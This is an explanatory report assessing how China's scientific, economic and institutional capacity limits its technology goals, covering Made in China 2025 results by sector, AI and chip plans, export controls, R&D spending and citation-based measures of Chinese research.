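# How far scientific, economic and institutional capacity limits China's technology ambitions

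## What is China trying to achieve, and what could limit it?

China's government aims to lead the world in advanced manufacturing, semiconductors and artificial intelligence (AI). It also wants technological self-reliance, which means making critical technologies at home so that foreign governments cannot cut off its supply. The Chinese Communist Party sets the direction, and the State Council, China's cabinet, issues the plans. Ministries, provinces and cities carry them out through industrial policy, supporting or directing chosen industries with subsidies, credit, tax relief, land, procurement or rules.

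China starts from a strong position as the world's largest manufacturer. According to EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation of the current national plan, China's annual economic output has passed 140 trillion yuan (about $20 trillion), and it spends 2.8% of that on research and development (R&D). Researchers disagree about how much more its science, economy and political institutions will allow it to achieve.

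### The plans

The State Council's *Made in China 2025*, issued in May 2015, sets out the first ten years of a longer programme to move China into the middle rank of manufacturing powers by 2035 and the front rank by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. China already had the world's biggest manufacturing sector, but officials judged it "large but not strong", with weak innovation and a heavy dependence on foreign core technology. *Made in China 2025* covers ten sectors: information technology (including chips), machine tools and robots, aircraft and spacecraft, ships, railways, new-energy vehicles, electrical equipment, farm machinery, new materials, and medicine. Chinese producers were to supply 40% of core components and key materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025. Larger manufacturers were to raise their R&D spending from 0.95% of revenue to 1.68% over the decade. Analysts still disagree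 about how many of the 2025 targets China met.

The national AI plan followed in July 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The planners wanted the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025, and 1 trillion by 2030. They also acknowledged that China lacked high-end chips and major original results in basic theory and core algorithms.

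The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, sets the government's priorities up to 2030. Its most quoted phrase dates from the previous October, when the Party's leadership called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, called the phrase's meaning unclear in *Beijing vows “extraordinary measures” for tech self-sufficiency* (2025), but expected a much more aggressive push to replace foreign technology. In EUCLERA's translation, which uses "unconventional measures" instead, the passage lists some methods, including prizes, subsidies that the state pays only after a project delivers, and special arrangements for moving talent onto major tasks.

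The new plan's targets are weaker than its language suggests. It calls for R&D spending to grow by more than 7% a year, or at least 40% over five years, but spending grew by 9.1% in 2025, so the target permits a slowdown. Planners also class the target as "anticipatory" rather than "binding", the label they give to targets for grain and energy capacity. On chips, they promise to improve advanced manufacturing and speed up work on equipment and materials, but give no figure for output or performance. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan.

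Such documents seem to be good evidence of where Beijing will push but weak evidence of what it will achieve. Rogier Creemers, a China scholar then at the Leiden Asia Centre, compared the AI plan to a Santa's list with little on how to achieve any of it. But in the same essay, part of Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, he warned against dismissing the plan as paperwork, because officials put political capital into drafting these texts and substantial funding follows.

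### The geopolitical purpose

All three plans tie technology to national power. The State Council's 2015 plan described competitive manufacturing as "the only way" for China to ensure its security and become a world power, and identified other countries' control of China's component supply as a problem. The AI plan described AI as a new focus of international competition. The current plan aims to "secure strategic initiative in fierce international competition" and projects substantial leaps in both economic and defence capability by 2035.

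Analysts differ on how much international competition drives China's AI plan. Creemers thought in 2017 that Chinese officials were mostly looking at problems at home, such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country, so it was wrong to see the plan as merely a ploy for world domination. Elsa Kania, writing in the same collection, treated international competition as central and stressed the plan's provisions for sharing advances between civilian and military users.

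Events since then have strengthened the security motive. In 2018 the United States banned sales of components to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, and showed how easily a foreign government could cripple a large Chinese firm. It then imposed restrictions on Huawei, a larger firm, and later on advanced chips. In *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026) argue that under Xi Jinping the priority moved from growth and catching up to security, self-reliance and leadership at the frontier. They searched Chinese academic journals from 2015 to 2025 for phrases representing 13 policy goals. Mentions of self-reliance grew fastest, followed by technology leadership, while employment and wages came last. The search measures what scholars write about, often in response to official cues, and not how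 money is spent. DiPippo and colleagues also find a domestic political motive, since the Party presents industrial success as proof that its system of government works.

Self-reliance is partly a defensive aim. A country can want to protect itself against being cut off from foreign technology without wanting to dominate anyone, and China's plans include both aims without separating them.

### Compute and export controls

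Much of the argument about AI concerns compute, the computing power available for training and running AI models. A modern model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training means adjusting them repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a short word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in practice. Training would take about 17 days with ten thousand of these chips and nearly six months with one thousand. Developers also need chips to serve their users and to run experiments before a big training run. Better software can make up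 for some missing chips, but with software of the same quality, more compute allows larger models, more experiments or more customers.

Export controls are rules that restrict what companies may sell abroad, usually by requiring a government licence. The main ones limiting China's technology ambitions are American, and they cover AI chips, the tools for making chips, and related services. The US government also claims authority over many foreign products that rely on American technology, and allied governments have added their own restrictions. As a result, China cannot freely buy the best AI chips or the machines it would need to make equivalents. The United States has changed the details repeatedly since it introduced its first sweeping chip rules in 2022.

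Despite the controls, Chinese firms can still get many foreign technologies they need, including high-purity silicon and chip-design software, according to *Domestic obstacles, global opportunities* (2026), a report from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China.

### Where the limits come from

China faces three kinds of domestic limit. Scientific limits concern whether its researchers and engineers can do the work, and especially its innovation capacity, meaning its ability to produce new technologies first. Economic limits concern money and demand. For example, local governments account for more than 85% of spending in China's main public budget, and MERICS describes many of them as short of cash and deep in debt. Institutional limits concern how the Party, ministries, cities, universities and firms direct talent and money, and whether new technology spreads once someone has it.

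Export controls are an external limit that a foreign government can tighten or lift in a day, while a shortage of engineers or heavy municipal debt takes longer to change.

These limits affect one another. In DigiChina's forum, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China interprets the new plan as an attempt to get more out of the chips China already has. Local officials had rushed to build data centres to meet regional targets, often without checking whether there was demand or enough grid capacity. State firms and agencies kept their own small installations, and only about 28% of Chinese computing ran on shared cloud services, against roughly 60% in the United States. Chips sitting unused in municipal data centres do not help AI companies that are short of them. On this account, poor coordination at home makes the foreign restrictions more damaging.

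The controls can also ease a limit on Chinese chipmakers, whose new chips struggle to find customers while buyers can get better American ones. When the controls restrict American chips, Chinese makers gain customers, revenue and experience. Beijing adds to this demand. Charles Sun of Yale reports in the forum that the finance ministry has proposed a 20% advantage for domestic products when public bodies compare bids, and that the AI developer Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips partly to qualify for public contracts. Sun leaves open whether the technical bets behind these incentives are sound; if they are not, the state will have steered its best companies onto inferior hardware.

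Economic weakness can in turn hold back science. Price wars and excess capacity have cut industrial profits since 2021, and MERICS expects companies to have less to spend on research as a result, just as the government becomes less able to subsidise them.

With so many limits, it is useful to identify the binding constraint, which is the shortage that limits output now. Easing any other shortage would change little. For example, a bus company with 50 buses and 30 drivers can run only 30 buses. Hiring ten more drivers would put ten more buses on the road, but buying ten more buses would change nothing. Drivers remain the binding constraint until the company has 50 of them, and then buses become the constraint.

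The same reasoning applies to Schaefer's claim that China's advanced chipmaking is now "an engineering problem", which the state can do little more to speed up. If that is right, extra subsidies will do little for chipmakers, and tight budgets will not slow them much either. Ben Murphy of Georgetown University, also writing in the forum, sees a different bottleneck. Compared with the United States, more of China's research breakthroughs happen in state universities and institutes, far from the companies that could turn them into products, and Murphy thinks this mismatch is getting worse. More research money would do little to fix it. Both accounts could be right, since chipmaking and the wider economy can have different binding constraints.

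### Three distinctions

Many disputes about China's prospects come from people answering different questions.

China's technological capacity can grow in absolute terms while falling relative to that of the United States. Suppose China has 2 units of compute and the United States has 10, and some years later China has 8 and the United States has 50. China's capacity has quadrupled, enough for many things it could not do before, but it has fallen from 20% of the American level to 16%. Whether that counts as success depends on the goal. China could supply 70% of its own components regardless of American progress, but that progress can prevent it from becoming the world's primary AI centre.

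A government can concentrate money and talent on a few industries and succeed in them while the rest of the economy slows. DiPippo and colleagues find impressive gains in China's priority industries, but also problems of weak demand and productivity that industrial policy does not resolve. The usual measure of productivity across the whole economy is total factor productivity, the part of output not explained by the amount of capital and labour used. According to MERICS, it grew in China by more than 4% a year from 2000 to 2009, by 2.3% in the following decade and by 1.7% from 2020 to 2023. Over the same period, Beijing promoted innovation more and more heavily. China's planners want breakthroughs in selected technologies and, by 2035, twice the output per person of 2020.

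A limit can delay a goal or prevent it. Engineering problems can usually be solved with enough time. If chipmaking difficulties delayed China by five years, it could miss its 2030 goal for AI and still be on course for its 2049 goal. But because China's population is ageing, the longer a project takes, the fewer workers there are to pay for it.

Whether a delay amounts to a defeat depends largely on how fast AI advances. Johanna Costigan, an editor of DigiChina's forum, contrasts Beijing's approach with that of the American laboratories. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, predicted that something equivalent to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-like abilities in all areas, could arrive within 12 to 24 months. China's planners only encourage researchers to explore paths towards general-purpose AI, and focus on using today's systems across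 the economy. A Chinese lag of two or three years could be decisive if AI of that kind comes soon and gives its first owners a lasting advantage, but it would mostly just cost China money if such AI comes slowly or followers can copy it cheaply.

### Overrated or underrated

Writers disagree about whether China is overrated or underrated. Skeptics point to debt, an ageing population, slowing productivity, political interference in business and continued dependence on foreign chips and tools. Some of them argue that China's power relative to America's is already near its peak, a view known as the "Peak China" thesis. Others think China is underrated because of the size of its industrial base, its supply of engineers, fierce competition among its firms and its record of catching up in industries where outsiders had doubted it. Many of them expect export controls to speed up China's move to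 self-reliance, which the controls were meant to slow. Many specialists hold a position in between, or a different view for each industry.

The camps often interpret the same facts differently. According to figures that Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University gives in the forum, Chinese factories can now make about 1,000 gigawatts of solar panels a year. China installed 315 gigawatts in 2025, nearly six times as much as in 2021. This can be read as evidence of an industry that no other country can match, or of factories that have three times the capacity their home market can absorb and are cutting prices until nobody makes a profit.

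## How much of Made in China 2025 was achieved?

The ten-year Made in China 2025 plan has ended, and researchers have compared its targets with the results. Most of the detailed targets come from a companion roadmap that an official advisory committee published in 2015, which sets more than 250 targets across the plan's ten sectors. The government calls the roadmap non-binding, but a vice-premier publicly endorsed it and analysts generally treat it as semi-official. In 2018, after complaints from the United States and other governments, the Chinese government began to drop the plan's name but continued its policies.

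The targets varied a lot in difficulty. In *Made in China 2025: Evaluating China's Performance*, Blaugher and Gordon (2025) point out that the shipbuilding targets mostly continued an existing trend, while the chip targets relied on projections that were far too optimistic. Both are staff researchers at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress. Whether a target was met therefore depends on how accurate the committee's 2015 forecasts were, as well as on what Chinese industry has done since.

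### Rhodium's four yardsticks

The most detailed assessment comes from Boullenois, Black and Rosen (2025), in *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, which the research firm Rhodium Group prepared for the US Chamber of Commerce. They ask whether China still needs to import a product, whether it still depends on foreign companies (including those with factories in China), whether Chinese companies compete successfully abroad, and whether they have reached the technological frontier. The answers can differ for the same product. In 2022, foreign firms had roughly 80% of the Chinese market for CT scanners, but imports met only about 40% of demand because those firms had moved much of their production to China.

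China made the most progress in reducing its dependence on imports. Boullenois and colleagues count China as dependent in a customs product category if it imports more than twice as much as it exports. They rate a sector "strong" if China is dependent in fewer than 10% of its categories and "weak" if it is dependent in more than 30%. Between 2015 and 2023, the dependent share fell from 30% to 22% in advanced electronics and nearly disappeared in rail and power equipment. It hardly changed in aerospace (41% to 40%) or in biotechnology and medical devices (39% to 38%). The measure is crude because averages hide the difference between simple and advanced goods. In 2019, for example, Chinese factories supplied 96% of the country's small tractors but only 17% of those with 200 horsepower or more. Industrial upgrading also created new demand for foreign equipment. High-tech imports grew from about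 $550 billion to $690 billion between 2015 and 2023, and imports of chipmaking machines more than tripled.

China had more success in making products at home than in replacing foreign companies. Boullenois and colleagues could judge seven targets for China-made products, of which China fully met four, partly met two and missed one. They could judge twelve targets for Chinese companies' share of the home market, of which China fully met two, partly met five and missed five. Foreign firms still account for 20% of industrial sales in China and 28% of its exports. They also supply more than 90% of the industrial software that Chinese companies use for research and development.

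China's results abroad were uneven. Its share of world exports rose from 28% to 40% in power equipment and from 3% to 9% in vehicles. By 2023, at least eight of the world's ten largest solar-panel companies were Chinese, as were six of the ten largest electric-vehicle battery makers. But Boullenois and colleagues also cite an analysis of the world's 2,000 largest companies in 2022, in which firms from mainland China and Hong Kong earned only 6% of global high-tech profits.

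China's share of the most-cited research papers rose by an average of 18 percentage points across a dozen fields related to the plan, but corporate research lagged behind. Chinese manufacturers spent 1.55% of their revenue on R&D in 2022, close to the plan's 2025 target of 1.68% but less than a third of the American figure of 5.1%. In Rhodium's survey of Chamber members, 62% expected their Chinese competitors to catch up within five to ten years, though half of the chip and chip-equipment firms expected it to take more than ten. These answers deserve some caution because the companies have a stake in how Washington sees Chinese competition and some of the groups were very small, such as the nine makers of advanced medical devices.

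### Why the verdicts differ

Blaugher and Gordon judge China mainly against the roadmap's own targets and conclude that it broadly met them in about half of the sectors. In *Made in China 2025 – successful enough to make an industrial-policy sequel credible* (2025), Andreas Mischer of MERICS finds clear success in three sectors, moderate success in five and limited success in two.

| Sector | Boullenois and colleagues | Blaugher and Gordon | Mischer |
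|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical equipment | Strong on all four yardsticks | Most targets met | Strong |
| Rail | Strong on all four | Train-speed target met, export target missed | Strong |
| New-energy and fuel-saving vehicles | Mixed on all four | All key targets met | Strong |
| Ships | Strong abroad, otherwise mixed | Most targets met or nearly met | Moderate |
| Farm machinery | Strong on imports and foreign firms, otherwise mixed | Most targets missed | Moderate |
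| Medicine and medical devices | Weak on imports and foreign firms, otherwise mixed | Drug targets met, most device targets missed | Moderate |
| Information technology | Mixed on all four | Chip targets missed | Moderate |
| New materials | Mixed abroad, otherwise weak | Unclear | Moderate |
| Machine tools and robots | Weak abroad, otherwise mixed | Most targets missed | Limited |
| Aerospace | Mixed abroad, otherwise weak | Aircraft targets missed, most space targets met | Limited |

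All three assessments rank electrical equipment among the most successful sectors and airliners and high-end machine tools among the least. They also agree that China remains well short of the frontier in advanced chips. Most of the disagreements come from definitions. Boullenois and colleagues include petrol cars, where Chinese companies are much weaker, in the vehicle sector, so they rate it lower than the other two assessments, which treat it as a triumph. For farm machinery, Boullenois and colleagues and Blaugher and Gordon both start from the estimate that Chinese production met about 90% of home demand in 2023. Boullenois and colleagues count the target as achieved because the 2020 target was 90%. Blaugher and Gordon use the 2025 target of 95% and give more weight to large machines, where foreign brands still have about 80% of sales.

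Mischer notes that CRRC, the state-owned train maker, had half of the world market in 2022. However, the roadmap called for 40% of the rail industry's sales to come from abroad by 2025, and only 16% did between 2020 and 2023. China was building nearly all of the world's new high-speed lines, so its trains went to Chinese customers. The missed export target is therefore a poor measure of CRRC's ability, but it is unclear how well the company would do without its home market.

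Counting targets gives the most favorable result. The *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported in 2024 that China had met 86% of about 260 targets. But such a count weights all targets equally, so 10,000 tonnes of graphene powder, a target China met by 2021, counts as much as a working jet engine.

Scott Kennedy, who studies Chinese business at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, uses a different scale in *The Power of Innovation* (2026). He asks both whether an industry succeeded and whether it disrupted the global market. He calls electric vehicles a disruptive success and medicines a success that conformed to the existing industry. In his view, airliners failed without disrupting the market. Advanced chips failed too, but he thinks the money Beijing has put into them may still distort the world market.

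Kennedy disagrees more seriously with Boullenois and colleagues about what comes next. He expects the uneven pattern to persist because it reflects lasting features of China's innovation system and of the global industries involved. Boullenois and colleagues think China could meet many of the missed targets before 2030, citing robots and biotechnology, where Chinese firms have gained quickly in the last few years. If they are right, the missed targets are mostly delays. So far the evidence supports them on robots and medicines, and Kennedy on airliners.

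Beijing's shift from growth to self-reliance also makes the plan's success harder to judge. According to Mischer, the plan's main purpose in 2015 was to keep China from getting stuck at middle income. Falling imports look like progress toward self-reliance, even if they did nothing to help China move past middle income.

### Electric vehicles and batteries

The roadmap called for annual sales of three million Chinese-made new-energy vehicles (battery-electric cars and plug-in hybrids) by 2025, with Chinese companies holding 80% of the home market. China passed the sales target in 2021, with 3.5 million. BYD, the largest producer, went from about 69,000 vehicles in 2015 to 4.3 million in 2024.

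Blaugher and Gordon estimate that Chinese brands held about 91% of the home market for electric vehicles in 2024. Chinese brands sold 62% of the 17 million electric vehicles bought worldwide that year, or about 10.5 million. About 562,000 of those were sold abroad, which leaves roughly 10 million of the 11 million sold in China. Mischer gives 90% for the first half of the year. Boullenois and colleagues also mark the target as fully achieved, although elsewhere they put Chinese companies at only 52% of the home market in 2023. That figure is hard to reconcile with their own verdict or the other estimates.

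Much of the success was domestic. Chinese brands sold only about 9% of the electric vehicles bought outside China, by the same calculation. Boullenois and colleagues put the figure at 17%, perhaps because they count Chinese-owned foreign brands such as Volvo.

Chinese electric car and battery makers entered a young industry in which no competitor had a long lead, and they had an enormous domestic car market. The state expanded the electric part of that market with rebates, tax exemptions, faster registration and charging points, which numbered 5.2 million by the end of 2022. Local governments bought electric buses and taxis. Between 2015 and 2019 the central government subsidized only vehicles with Chinese-made batteries, and its list of approved suppliers left out Samsung, LG and Panasonic. Chinese companies now have about 85% of the world's battery cell manufacturing capacity.

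Petrol cars are a useful comparison with electric ones because the country, the buyers and many of the companies were the same. Foreign firms still had around 60% of the petrol car market in 2024, and China missed the roadmap's target for fuel-saving vehicles, so a large home market was not enough for success. But petrol cars, unlike electric ones, had strong foreign incumbents and lost the government's favour as its attention moved to electric cars, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered more.

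Even China's electric cars depend on some foreign parts, including advanced chips and anti-lock brakes. The industry's price war has also left most of its companies unprofitable.

### Airliners

Chinese airliners were supposed to take 5% of the home market by 2020 and 10% by 2025. COMAC, the state-owned manufacturer, was due to deliver a 150-seat jet by 2020 and a 280-seat one by 2025. A Chinese engine, the CJ-1000A, was due to be in commercial use by 2025. COMAC missed all of these dates. It delivered the first of the smaller jets, the C919, in late 2022. It delivered 13 in 2024, about 7% of domestic demand. In 2025 it delivered 15, against an original target of 75, according to Kennedy's *China's High-Tech Drive in 10 Charts*. The larger jet was still in detailed design in late 2025, and the engine was in trials.

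The C919 flies on LEAP engines from CFM, a French-American joint venture that needs an American licence to supply them. Almost every other critical system is also American, European or Japanese. Chinese sources described the aircraft as 60% domestically produced by 2022, with the highest share in the airframe. But in a CSIS count of its main suppliers in 2020, nearly three-fifths were American and another third European. Only 14 were from China, and half of those were joint ventures with foreign companies. Boullenois and colleagues found little change by 2024.

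Technical complexity is a likely reason for China's shortfall in commercial aircraft. Several countries, including China, make good military jet engines, but only three companies make commercial ones, which have to be cheap to run as well as powerful. Kennedy also blames poor coordination at COMAC and the need for approval by American and European regulators. The European agency has said it cannot certify the C919 before 2028. A lack of customers does not explain the shortfall, because China is one of the world's largest aviation markets, the state owns its main airlines, and COMAC reported more than a thousand orders by 2023.

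Access to foreign technology mattered too. When China began building high-speed railways, it required Siemens, Alstom, Kawasaki and Bombardier to work with Chinese partners to win contracts, and by 2009 Chinese manufacturers had about 85% of the home market. Aircraft companies were more careful, partly because of export controls, and mostly limited their Chinese ventures to final assembly, maintenance and less sensitive parts. COMAC could buy engines but did not learn to make them. Buying them probably gave China an airliner years earlier, but it left foreign governments able to halt production.

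COMAC has done better with the C909, a smaller regional jet. The company makes 20 to 30 a year, and airlines in Laos and Vietnam fly some. The aircraft has a shorter range than its rivals and burns more fuel, but Chinese airlines have bought no foreign regional jets since C909 deliveries began. State demand can evidently keep an inferior aircraft in production long enough for its maker to gain experience.

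### Machine tools and robots

Computer-controlled machine tools cut metal into precise parts for almost every other industry. The best can move along at least four axes, which lets them cut complicated shapes. Chinese companies were supposed to have 80% of the home market for high-end machines by 2025. They had 8% in 2018 and about 16% in 2022. Blaugher and Gordon compare the 80% target with a share of about one-third, but that share covers machines of every grade, so the shortfall in high-end machines was larger. Chinese producers have more than 99% of the low-end market, where they compete so hard on price that the industry's profits fell by 77% in 2024.

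Robot manufacturing has progressed faster. Chinese companies' share of the domestic market rose from 18% in 2015 to about 52% in the first three quarters of 2024 by Blaugher and Gordon's figures, or 48% for the full year by Mischer's. The target was 70%. China makes about 30% of key robot components at home, also against a target of 70%. It is nearly self-sufficient in mid-range parts but imports 70% of its actuators, which move a robot's joints, and 90% of its ball screws, threaded shafts that turn a motor's rotation into precise straight-line movement.

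The roadmap also set a target of one or two Chinese companies among the world's top five robot makers. China has one because Midea, an appliance maker, bought the German firm Kuka in 2016. No leading home-grown manufacturer has even 2% of the world market by value. The purchase of Kuka gave Beijing control of an important supplier, but it is poor evidence of China's innovation capacity.

Chinese robot makers also had a huge home market. China has 41% of the world's installed industrial robots and subsidises factories that buy more. This demand helped Chinese firms sell simpler machines, while Japanese and European companies kept the market for expensive ones. Manufacturers that need precision have good reason to keep buying Japanese parts that work, even if the government would prefer that they buy Chinese ones. High-end suppliers also rely on know-how that they have built up over decades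 and seldom share.

Kennedy gives a small example of the same problem. In 2015 Li Keqiang, then premier, complained that China could not make good tips for ballpoint pens and had to import them from Switzerland and Japan. The state gave producers more than $20 million to solve this. In 2017 a state-owned steelmaker announced that it had succeeded, but making a good part once is easier than making billions at a price and quality that customers prefer. In 2023 China's imports of pen tips were still growing, and most Chinese firms in the supply chain still used imported tips.

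### What would have happened without the plan?

These scorecards compare China in 2025 with China in 2015 or with the roadmap. They do not show how much the plan itself achieved, because that would require estimating how China would have developed without it.

Some of the successes were well under way by 2015. Chinese companies already had more than 95% of the home market for wind turbines, and Chinese yards delivered 36% of the world's new ships by tonnage, up from 5% in 1999. DJI, the leading drone maker, had half of the North American market before the plan began, and the roadmap set only vague goals for drones. China's share of world manufacturing rose from 14% in 2008 to 26% in 2015, and then by only three more percentage points by 2023. This slowdown does not show that the plan failed, because growth from a higher base is harder. But a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate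 the plan's effect, because it would include a lot of momentum from earlier years, some of which came from earlier industrial policy.

Comparing the plan's sectors with the rest of the economy is a slightly better way to judge its effect. Boullenois and colleagues find that China's share of world exports rose faster in most of the targeted sectors than in other manufacturing. But officials chose industries with good prospects, and some of these would probably have grown faster anyway. Companies outside the targeted sectors also received support, so the comparison can understate what the support did. Average grants to listed companies outside those sectors rose at least as much as grants to those inside, although tax relief followed the plan more closely.

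A firm-level study published in 2024 by the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of European economists, tried to measure the plan's effect on companies directly. According to a summary by Boullenois and colleagues, the plan steered subsidies into R&D at targeted firms, but those firms made no substantial gains in productivity or profitability. This is the best available evidence that the subsidies achieved less than the scorecards suggest, but it is a limited test of the whole plan. Besides grants, Beijing used cheap credit, protected markets and rules on public purchasing. A company that switches to a slightly worse Chinese component may also lose money while doing exactly what the government wants, and research spending can take years to raise productivity.

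Some Chinese companies bought from domestic suppliers because they feared American restrictions, so those purchases are not evidence that the plan worked. Kennedy adds that Chinese businesses have often succeeded despite government policy and received official endorsement only afterwards.

The effect of particular rules is easier to see. In 2021 Beijing told public hospitals to buy a rising share of 315 kinds of medical and scientific equipment from factories in China. Over the next two years, imports of CT scanners fell by 45% and imports of ultrasound scanners by 47%. Some of that fall may be due to fading pandemic demand, since 2021 was a peak year. But foreign companies surveyed by Rhodium ranked Chinese purchasing rules and import barriers second only to market growth among their reasons for moving production to China. So the plan probably changed where companies made their products,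 but there is much less evidence that it made Chinese firms better at inventing them.

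## Does China have the science and the scientists?

Inventing new products, as opposed to making existing ones well, depends partly on research. By the usual indicators, China now does about as much research as the United States, or more. It spends a similar amount, publishes far more papers, receives most of the world's AI patents and trains more PhD scientists. But none of these indicators measures scientific ability directly, and several overstate China's.

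### Spending

In March 2026 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that compiles the standard research statistics, reported that China and the United States each spent about $1 trillion on R&D in 2024. The National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026), an official American report, gives $1.03 trillion for China and $1.01 trillion for the United States.

These figures use purchasing power parity, an exchange rate based on the prices of similar goods and services in two countries. Wages and many prices are lower in China, so a yuan buys more there than it would if exchanged for dollars at the market rate and spent in the United States. China spent about 3.6 trillion yuan on R&D in 2024, and how that compares with US spending depends heavily on the exchange rate used.

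| Yuan per dollar | China's R&D spending, 2024 | Share of the American total |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (latest parity estimate) | $1.03 trillion | 102% |
| 4 (parity in 2020) | about $0.9 trillion | 90–95% |
| About 7 (market rate) | about $0.5 trillion | about 50% |

The OECD prefers parity rates for international comparisons but warns that they are designed for whole economies, not for research. They reflect rents and restaurant meals as well as salaries. Laboratory staff may be cheap in China, but imported microscopes are not, so the true ratio probably lies between the parity and market figures. A Chinese lead of 2% is therefore too small to mean much. The long-run change is much clearer. Even at market rates, China's spending rose from 8% of the American level in 2004 to 44% in 2014, but only to 50% by 2024.

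China devotes a smaller share of its R&D spending to basic research than the United States does. China's National Bureau of Statistics (2026), in its yearly communiqué on science funding, defines basic research as work that seeks new knowledge with no particular application in mind. Such research received 7.2% of Chinese R&D spending in 2025, while 81.5% went to developing products and processes. In the United States, basic research received $145 billion of $993 billion in 2024, or just under 15%, according to Andrews and Shaffer's article for the Association of American Universities, *Growing Imbalance in U.S. R&D Spending Threatens Long-Term Innovation Leadership*. China spent about 250 billion yuan on basic research that year, which is about half the American amount at the latest purchasing power parity rate and a quarter at the market exchange rate.

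A low share for basic research matters more to a country that wants to be first than to one that is catching up. Scientists publish most basic results, so Chinese engineers can build on discoveries that other countries paid for. But the people who make a discovery usually understand it best and can start using it soonest. China's basic research spending grew by 13.3% in 2025, against 8.2% for all R&D in current prices. If both rates continued, basic research would still take about seven years to reach 10% of all R&D spending.

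Companies account for 77% of R&D in both China and the United States. A scorecard from ITIF (2026), a Washington research group that campaigns for more American R&D, compares company R&D spending in nine advanced industries, adjusted for the size of each economy. American firms led in eight of the nine in 2014, but by 2024 they had lost the lead in four.

### Papers

The Nature Index (2026) counts articles in 178 selective journals and conference proceedings and divides the credit for each article among its authors' institutions. China overtook the United States in 2023. In 2024 it was credited with 32,122 articles, against 22,083 for the United States, according to a *Nature* article reposted by UkrINTEI, a Ukrainian research institute. In 2025 China's output grew by another 22.4% and America's by 4.2%. The index added 33 titles in its latest edition but recalculated 2024 with the same titles,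 so the additions do not explain the growth. Nine of the ten leading institutions are now Chinese.

Xinhua's *China remains world's top contributor to high-quality research* (2026) reports that China ranks first in five of the index's seven fields, including chemistry, physical sciences and biology. The United States leads in health and social sciences. The index shows whose work editors and referees accept, but not what happens to a paper after publication.

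The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) also tries to measure influence in its Critical Technology Tracker, which counts only the most-cited 10% of papers in 74 technologies over five years. In the March 2026 update, which covers 2021 to 2025, China leads in 69 technologies, up from 66 a year earlier. ASPI sees a high risk of a Chinese monopoly in 41 of them. It applies that label when the leading country produces at least three times as much high-impact research as the runner-up and has at least eight of the world's top ten institutions, according to ASPI's explanation of its method (2024).

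"Monopoly" here refers to research papers. ASPI says that it measures the intensity of research rather than a country's current level of technology, and that it regards this intensity as a sign of future strength. A country can publish heavily in a field and still lag in the technology. China produced 44% of the world's semiconductor papers in 2024, by the National Science Board's count, but missed its chip targets. ASPI also places Iran ahead of the United States in smart materials and biofuels, though Iranian industry is very unlikely to be ahead in either.

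Fraud inflates paper counts too. The National Science Board warns of paper mills, businesses that fabricate studies and sell authorship, and cites an estimate that their output doubles every year and a half. The warning is global and does not give China's share, so it is a reason to distrust raw totals for any country. ASPI removes retracted papers from its data, but this helps only when a journal has already caught the fraud.

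### Who cites Chinese research

Judging research by citation counts assumes that researchers cite the work they find most useful. If they favour their compatriots, this can raise the score of a country with many researchers. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025) tested for this bias in *Paper tiger?*, using 3.75 million articles published in 461 leading English-language journals between 2000 and 2021, and about 202 million citations to them.

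A large country will naturally receive many citations from home because it has many authors. Qiu and colleagues therefore compare the actual share of home citations with the share they would expect if nationality made no difference:

*home bias = share of a country's citations that come from home − its share of the world's publications*

Chinese papers received 57.2% of their citations from China, while China's share of publications would predict only 14.9%. The gap of 42.3 percentage points is China's home bias. Iran and India come next with 23.2 points each, and the United States has 15.9. China has the largest bias in 18 of 20 scientific fields, and it remains an outlier after adjusting for distance, language and differences between fields and periods. In contrast, its home bias in exports is among the lowest.

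Qiu and colleagues then correct the rankings by reducing each country's home citations to the expected number. Of every 100 citations to Chinese papers, about 43 come from abroad and count in full. The other 57 come from within China and are reduced to 15, leaving 58 in all. China's total falls from 16.9 million citations to a little under 10 million, and its rank falls from second to fourth, behind the United States, Britain and Germany. In citations per paper, it falls from 14th to 20th.

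The corrected ranking is less damaging to China than it looks, because it covers more than two decades of work and China published much less for most of that time than it does now. China's share of articles in these journals rose from 1.1% in 2000 to 25.8% in 2021, and its newest papers had little time to gather citations. A ranking of recent work alone could look quite different.

The correction also treats all excess home citations as undeserved. Some probably are. In an appendix, Qiu and colleagues find that in countries with a strong home bias, home citations are less likely than foreign ones to concern the same topic as the paper they cite. They suggest, but do not test, that Chinese academics may cite powerful colleagues who can influence their grants and promotions. But when Chinese laboratories lead a field, other Chinese laboratories have good reason to cite them.

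The home share of China's citations may be high partly because foreign researchers overlook good Chinese papers, which would raise the share even if Chinese researchers cited fairly. *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese Scientific Giants?*, an earlier study by the same three economists, found signs of this in chemistry. American researchers cited Chinese chemists' articles 28% less than comparable articles from other countries, even after careful controls for quality. The gap was smaller only for Chinese chemists with unusually strong American networks. Raw counts therefore probably overstate China's influence, but the corrected count may understate the quality of its research.

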